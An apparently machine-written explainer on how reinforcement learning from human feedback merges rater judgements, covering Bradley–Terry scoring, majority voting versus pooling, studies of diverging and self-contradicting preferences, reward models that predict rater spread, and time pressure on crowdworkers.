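# Why averaging human feedback across raters can degrade reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models

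## How human comparisons become one reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model continues a prompt in whatever way that text makes likely, which is often wrong, rude or irrelevant. Developers want an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to the facts. Almost anyone can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical reward that a training algorithm can increase.

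The people who choose between responses are called raters, annotators, labellers or crowd workers, and they are usually paid contractors. They disagree with one another, know different amounts, and make mistakes. The standard method still merges their choices into a single score. Merging sometimes removes errors and sometimes removes the most useful information in the data, depending largely on why the raters disagreed.

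*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained a program to act in settings such as Atari games without a reward from the game itself. A single human overseer compared pairs of short stretches of the program's behaviour, and the researchers fitted a reward function to those choices, so there was no averaging across raters. By 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models, training them to continue a text in a given style and to summarise. OpenAI developed the work on summaries further in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and extended it to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Over the course of this work, a hired team replaced the single overseer.

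### The pipeline, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that later work usually follows in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used judgements from about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, into InstructGPT.

Before the contractors compared any answers, they wrote good answers to prompts themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning gives the later steps a sensible starting point.

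The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair became a preference label, which recorded the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not who the rater was.

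Next the team trained a reward model on the labels from about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score any answer, including ones no human has read.

The language model itself, called the policy in reinforcement learning, changes only in the last step. The policy answered prompts from another set of 31,000 that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. The raters took no part in this step, so the policy could learn from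 them only what the reward model had learned from their comparisons.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with merged feedback from about 40 people, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The merged signal carried a great deal of useful information, and any criticism of merging has to be consistent with that.

Four years after InstructGPT, human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses them alongside two others. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can mark an answer against written criteria, and a formula combines the marks into a score. An AI model can also rank answers in place of the human rater.

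Developers still collect human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. OpenAI's descriptions are vaguer. Its system card for GPT-5.5 refers to data from users, human trainers and researchers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals alongside synthetic data, but doesn't mention preference labels by name. Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight human comparisons have in the newest models.

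### From choices to scores

A label says who won. To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the gaps between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own written answers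 averaged 0.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as an average over all labels of

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss on a comparison is 0.05 if the reward model scores the response the rater preferred 3 points above the other, and 3.05 if it scores that response 3 points below.

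Now suppose that many labels exist for the same two answers and that A won a share p of them. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero, so σ(d) = p, which rearranges to

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a label favours A. It is 0.41 when 60% of the labels favour A, 1.10 at 75%, and 2.20 at 90%.

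The gap depends only on the share of labels that favour A, not on how strongly raters prefer it. If 95% of raters notice and mildly like a trivial improvement in wording, the gap is 2.94. If a correction matters enormously to 60% of raters, while the other 40% slightly prefer the uncorrected text, the gap is 0.41. In the Bradley–Terry model, near-unanimity implies a large difference in quality. That is reasonable if all raters use the same hidden scores and differ only by noise, but much less so if they don't.

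### From scores to behaviour

In the last step of the pipeline, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the ideal trained one, then for every answer y to a given prompt

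π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows where it is heading. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For two answers Z cancels, and the odds of A against B change by the factor exp(d / β).

With the log-odds gap from above, that factor is (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. For a given split among raters, β therefore determines how strongly the trained policy favors the majority's answer. Suppose the starting policy gives only two answers, each half the time. The table shows how often the trained policy would give answer A for a few illustrative values of β.

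| Share of labels for A | Score gap | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.5 | A's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 67% | 0.69 | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly, but at β = 0.1 it almost never produces an answer that 40% of the labels favoured. Strong optimisation turns a small lead in the scores into a near-certainty in the output, whether the lead came from sound judgement or from who happened to be rating that day.

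Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the preference labels without a separate reward model. It inverts the closed formula so that β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) serves as the score. The labels are the same three-entry records, and DPO merges the raters as thoroughly as a reward model does.

### Two places where averaging happens

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes an aggregation step in which developers combine several raters' judgements of the same output before training the reward model. They usually do this by majority vote, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes as the most common aggregation technique in traditional machine learning. The majority's judgement is recorded as a "hard" label of 1 or 0, without the size of the majority.

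Developers can also record how the votes split. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts hard labels with soft ones, which record the whole distribution of votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for instance, converts the votes on each pair into a share of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Soft labels still lose some information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a dataset in which raters could call an answer "slightly" or "clearly" better, but counts either rating as one vote and splits each tie into half a vote for each answer.

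Voting on a pair requires several raters, but often there is only one. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one rater's choice per pair as the realistic case. The disagreement is then spread across similar prompts. For example, one rater prefers the brief answer to a question about tax, and another prefers the thorough answer to a very similar question. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater, so it has to give brief answers to such questions one score. The score that minimises the loss lies at the log odds across all the similar cases. This averaging, called pooling, happens without anyone choosing it, and there are no split votes in the data to reveal it. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes all raters share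 one preference mechanism, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is short and reassuring. Answer B is longer and warns that the drugs can interact. Two of three raters pick A and the other picks B.

If two of three raters prefer A to B, a majority vote reduces their labels to a single record in which A beat B. The loss for that record, −ln σ(d), keeps falling as the reward gap d grows, so taken alone it pushes the gap up without limit, as if A were certain to win. Only the limits of training and the labels on similar pairs limit its growth. Pooling keeps all three records, two wins for A and one for B. A's share of the wins is then two thirds, so the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69.

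The difference is smaller over many similar pairs, but it remains. If each rater independently has a two-thirds chance of picking the reassuring answer, a majority of three picks it 20 times in 27 (74%), and the reward gap is 1.05 instead of 0.69. Majority voting enlarges whatever lead an answer already has. That helps if A is better and the dissenting raters made mistakes, but in this example it would make the policy more likely to leave out the warning.

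### Why raters disagree

Nothing in a split of two to one reveals its cause, and there are at least four candidates.

The lone dissenter may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. Such random errors are independent between raters and favour no particular sort of answer, so they are the only kind that averaging removes well.

The dissenter may instead be a pharmacist who knows that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make the tablets less effective, while the other two raters don't. If each rater has one vote, the pharmacist is outvoted. A common model of unequal reliability, which Liu and colleagues review, gives each rater a choice sharpness s and multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by s. A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large s almost always picks the answer with the higher score. (Many papers call this quantity β, but it is unrelated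 to the β of the KL penalty.) The pharmacist may be no better than anyone else at judging poems, though. Liu and colleagues object that one number per person is too crude, because the same rater may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

It is also possible that the two votes for A reflect a preference most people share for short, confident answers. Then three hundred raters would split about as the three did, and hiring more would only make the wrong result look better supported, because a shared bias shows up mainly as agreement. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training by noting that a model should know about a misconception held by half of people without asserting it in half of its answers. But raters come from the same population, so many of them may hold the misconception too.

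Finally, raters may disagree without any of them making a mistake. For example, two may want a quick answer while the third wants the details. Researchers use the term "diverging preferences" for cases where raters prefer different answers and at least one of them feels strongly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that in cases of disagreement "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

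Coyne argues that how developers should handle disagreement among raters depends on why they asked raters in the first place. If raters only extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, or report on a matter of fact, dissent can count as noise and a majority vote is defensible. If they report what a community prefers, the disagreement is part of what developers set out to measure, and a yes-or-no label destroys it. Coyne also recognises a role in which raters have some authority to decide as representatives of the public, which makes the choice of voting rule a question of fairness. He places InstructGPT in the first group because Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But he also points out that they told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard,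 so different raters may well have been answering different questions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. If two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the same answer in 76, their agreement rate is 76%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two raters choosing at random would agree about half the time.

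Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures agreement beyond chance, and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and agree on 76. If each rater picks the long answer 50 times, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ is (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52. If each picks it 80 times, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ falls to (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The agreement rate is the same, but most of it now follows from a shared habit of picking the long answer. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which would give a κ of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 0.5.

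Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. κ corrected for the raters' preference for long answers only because the example labelled answers by length. If the labels had been "left" and "right", with the long answer equally often on each side, chance agreement would have returned to one half and κ to 0.52. Coyne also objects to using agreement as a test of quality when raters are supposed to represent a varied public, since there is no reason to expect them to agree. Developers also partly determine the agreement they measure by selecting the raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, kept only raters who met a minimum standard of speed and of agreement with the researchers.

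## How often raters disagree, and what the reward model learns from it

In the early RLHF projects, two people comparing the same pair of answers typically agreed on the better one about three quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. The published rates are similar, although the projects measured agreement between different sets of people.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
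|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 2020 | Rater with rater, training data | 72% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Rater with researcher, selected pairs | 77% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Researcher with researcher, selected pairs | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rater with rater, the screened team that labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rater with rater, a separate unscreened team | 77.3% |

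*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the raters weren't obviously worse at the task than the people who had designed it. Agreement depended heavily on the difficulty of the pair. Researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and on about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a human. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that someone had missed, or it may have settled what to value. The instructions to raters listed six qualities of a good summary but gave no fixed rule for weighing them against each other.

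Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful answers. A second team that wasn't screened agreed with each other more often, which is one more reason not to treat agreement as a measure of quality. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, about as well as another rater's choice would have. The drop is small, but the raters were all OpenAI's contractors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

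All this disagreement could be random error. Suppose each rater independently picks the better summary with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a 72% agreement rate implies that a is about 83%. The majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and would agree with an equally reliable researcher on 78% of pairs. The summarisation team ran a similar test on the pairs with enough labels, and the most common of three labels agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label.

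So the random-error account fits the summarisation data quite well. But the researchers on that project trained the raters to apply a single standard, which was the researchers' own judgement of a good summary. A general assistant also has to write poems, explain physics and decide what to refuse, so its raters have many more ways to differ.

### Split votes in newer datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreement on such open-ended requests, most of which came from real conversations between users and chatbots. It uses two existing datasets, whose creators helped the researchers release the individual ratings that earlier versions had merged.

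MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters from a pool of 189 people on the recruitment site Prolific judged each pair. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States. These raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so models trained on it learned from data that showed more agreement than the full set of ratings.

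The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Cohen's κ was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These values are quadratic weighted, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. If one rater chooses "A is much better" and another chooses "B is much better", the penalty is much larger than if they choose "A is slightly better" and "tie". The values therefore aren't comparable to the κ of about 0.45 estimated earlier for InstructGPT's simple two-way choices.

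A diverging share of 39% does not by itself show that the disagreement is more than random error. Four independent raters who each pick the better answer 83% of the time would all agree on only 48% of pairs. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref allowed ties and the definition of divergence excludes mild splits. Still, counting split votes can't show why raters disagreed, so someone has to read the answers to find out.

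### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten reasons for disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58) by a strict measure that required exactly the same set of reasons. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several reasons.

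| Class | Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
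| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word answer that said, in effect, that it depends on the person. Other researchers had found that raters favour long answers on average, but individual raters often differ on how much detail they want. One of the vague prompts told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One answer introduced itself as a robust and scalable server and the other printed a command prompt and waited, both of which are reasonable interpretations of the request.

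Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, and that most come from individual taste rather than rater error. If so, taking a majority vote on these pairs mostly discards information about raters' preferences rather than correcting errors.

The conclusion is plausible, but the coding is weaker evidence for it than the percentages make it seem. The researchers coded visible differences between the answers, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout. If a rater had clicked at random on the necklace question, a coder would still have found a sensible reason for the split vote. The taxonomy has no category for a rater's slip. Its "errors" are faults in the answers, which some raters overlooked or took less seriously than others did. In those cases one side may have been right, and the raters may have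 differed in expertise.

### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Developers want the reward model's scores to reflect disagreement between raters, whatever its cause. If the model gives a contested pair of responses the same large score gap as a pair raters agree on, training will push the policy just as hard towards a response that only some raters preferred.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. Some models used the Bradley–Terry loss. Others, trained only on HelpSteer2, used regression to predict the 1-to-5 score that raters gave each answer. The researchers trained two versions of each model, one on merged labels and one with each rater's label as a separate example.

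The regression model trained on merged labels scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. When raters' preferences diverged, the average gap was 1.22 points, rising to 1.34 when they were sharply split. For pairs that most raters called a tie, it was 0.86. The model therefore treated answers that people strongly disagreed about more like a clear win than a tie.

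The models generally favoured one answer less strongly when trained on every label instead of merged labels. The regression model's reward gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties. For MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's probability that the favoured answer would win on agreed pairs fell from 79% to 67%. But the researchers report that diverging pairs still got gaps similar to those of agreed pairs.

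The formula d = ln(p / (1 − p)) gives a small gap for a split vote, but it describes the best fit when many labels exist for the same two answers. On a new pair, the reward model would have to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and nothing in its training specifically rewards that. It also gives each answer only one number, so it cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that each have passionate supporters.

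AI judges were similarly decisive. The researchers tested a widely used judging prompt and counted how often the judge declared a winner. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of pairs on which they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Where raters had split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever some users think it should would lose points in such an evaluation.

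### Predicting the spread as well as the score

To represent division among raters, Zhang and colleagues made the reward model output two numbers for each answer: a mean μ for how much people like it, and a standard deviation σ for how much they differ. They treat the reward of an answer as a draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so the gap between two answers A and B is also normally distributed, with

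mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

The correlation ρ accounts for a rater's tendency to judge two similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers base ρ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

The model then turns the distribution into predicted labels. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted mix of labels resembles the mix raters gave.

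Two pairs of answers can both have a mean gap of zero but differ in how much the gap varies across raters. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will significantly prefer A, and another 23% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

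The researchers measured how well each model could detect contested pairs, those on which raters were sharply split, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a model correctly tells a randomly chosen contested pair from a randomly chosen agreed one. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers took a small score gap as the sign of a contested pair, and for the new model they used a formula that also counts a large σ as a sign.

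| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Full distribution of 1–5 scores | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

All the ordinary models scored below 0.5, so a small gap was, if anything, a sign that raters agreed. Size didn't help, as two much larger reward models that were among the best of their time, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. The reported gain of 0.16 is the difference between the ordinary models and the new ones, for instance between 0.458 and 0.615 on MultiPref. The new models lost little or no accuracy, which is the share of individual raters' choices that a model predicts.

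The model in the table's last row predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It detected divisive answers best on HelpSteer2, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the model would mistake one for the other almost four times in ten. That may be enough to find the most divisive prompts in a large collection, and the researchers used their best detector this way on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests marked by an AI judge. They read the 50 examples it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, one answer complied and another refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. The researchers did not train a policy on the new rewards, so their experiments don't show whether those rewards would improve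 a chatbot's behavior.

### Raters who contradict themselves

The comparisons so far have been between different people, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether individual raters agree with themselves. They argue that a developer has to know whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political survey question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. With a constructed preference, the person does care about something relevant, but forms the judgement on the spot from whatever is most noticeable. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed, for example,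 that people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected one the higher score. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers from raters in two datasets where the same person had judged the same or similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency.

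The broadest figures are hard to interpret. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%) counted as inconsistent, but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, over a far larger pool, gives 54.9%. Also, not all of these raters contradicted themselves. Requiring identical answers as well as identical prompts reduced the number of inconsistent pairs from 135 to 65. In the other 70, the rater had scored two different answers to the same prompt and could reasonably like one more than the other.

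After they also required the same model, 44 much cleaner cases remained. In each, one person gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores that differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One rater saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) 89 and then 15.

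The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to take a side on whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The same answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as when a rater gave both a 47 and a 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt. The last was a real but unsettled opinion about politics.

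These shares cover only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification depends heavily on content. The coders classified all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, partly because they had asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. A rater's score for a greeting might also depend on which other answers were fresh in the rater's mind. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

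PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers looked at seven pairs of similar prompts, which up to 100 people had rated. In the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone might disagree about the reactor pair because "ignoring alarms" sounds more like sabotage than "maximize reactor power output" does.

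The averages for these pairs matter more for RLHF than the extreme cases. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, 22.2% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the means were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Some ratings rose and others fell, so averaging removed the effect of the wording. For the two reactor prompts, 24.2% of raters gave ratings that far apart, and the mean fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because the wording shifted many ratings in the same direction.

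### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient. If so, weighting all raters equally would bias the combined verdict towards permitting harmful requests.

For this, the researchers used another measure of inconsistency. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation expected in that rater's scores on a random set of prompts of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across random prompts. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65.

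The correlation is strong, but it links inconsistency to leniency only if the ratio measures inconsistency. Some prompts within a theme are much worse than others. One rater might score every prompt about self-harm near 95, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about which household objects a worried parent should lock away. The second rater's scores vary more and have a lower mean, so by this measure that rater is both more inconsistent and more lenient, though they may just have read the prompts more carefully. The data are compatible with unstable judgement, finer judgement, or both.

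The researchers also used this ratio to test whether filtering raters changes majority votes. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. They then compared votes from the whole pool with votes from raters on one side of the median ratio. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but it doesn't give the total needed to check the percentage.

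The simulation shows that the choice of raters changes verdicts when only five people vote, but it can't show whether the filtered verdicts are better, because there is no independent record of which prompts are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a reward model or a policy on the filtered ratings, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve either.

The researchers tested whether a developer could identify inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' ratios. The ratios also formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters that a developer could exclude.

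### Error, information or no opinion

The usual pipeline treats a dissenting label as an error. Zhang and colleagues think it is mostly information about what different people want, which a reward model should keep. Ghafouri and colleagues think both positions assume too readily that the rater has an opinion. If the rater has none, the label is neither a mistaken judgement nor a minority view. It would be pointless to build a personalised model around the rater who gave one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

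Inconsistencies average out over many labels unless people's judgements shift in a common direction, so averaging works for the prompts about reverse-engineering an app but not for those about the reactor. A richer noise model could include a separate choice sharpness s for each rater and an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such models put every label on one scale of noisiness, even though a label that depends on the wording contains something to recover as long as the wording stays fixed, and a label from someone with no opinion doesn't. They don't want to discard all unstable choices. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they consider that a weak preference and see nothing wrong with training on it.

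The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and because they vary with the wording and type of content. This argument is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for PRISM, where 26 of the 44 contradictions concerned greetings, thanks or plain facts. An attentive person should find it easiest to be consistent on those items, and carelessness explains a 10 for "Hi there!" at least as well as the lack of an attitude does.

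The findings may apply only partly to RLHF, because both datasets contain scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone who gives an answer 60 one week and 85 the next may well prefer it to a poor alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task than answering the survey questions Converse studied, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices. They expect trouble mainly with judgements about values, such as political neutrality or harm. They also admit that it is unknown how common the problem is in the data developers use, partly because the most widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgements from the same person.

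Asking raters to judge some items twice would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add $250. If a rater dissents both times, the dissent is probably not a random slip. If the rater's choice changes, whether from carelessness or indifference, the original vote deserves less weight. But a consistent rater can still be wrong, or can understand "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". In the ibuprofen example, the pharmacist would warn about the blood-pressure tablets both times, and a rater who wrongly believed the combination harmless would approve the reassuring answer both times.

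## Careless and random labels, and how much averaging repairs

A preference label looks the same in the data whether the rater studied both answers or clicked on one at random. Many raters work against time limits or from confusing instructions, and some have a chatbot do the work, all of which can lead to mistakes. If these mistakes are independent and favour no particular kind of answer, averaging over many labels removes most of their effect. How well this works depends on how many bad labels there are, which prompts they affect, and how hard developers optimise the reward afterwards.

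### Time limits, piece rates and poor instructions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes the conditions of data workers in the United States, based on a survey of 160 people and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced the report with the advocacy group TechEquity and announced the results in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). They found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Respondents had many different jobs, such as rating search results and moderating content, and only some compared a language model's answers.

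Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of this group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Another, on the rating platform Outlier, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker lost the pay for it.

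Piece rates create a similar pressure. ICCR, a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate responsibility, explains that crowdwork platforms pay for each completed task. A rater who reads both answers carefully therefore earns less per hour than one who skims them.

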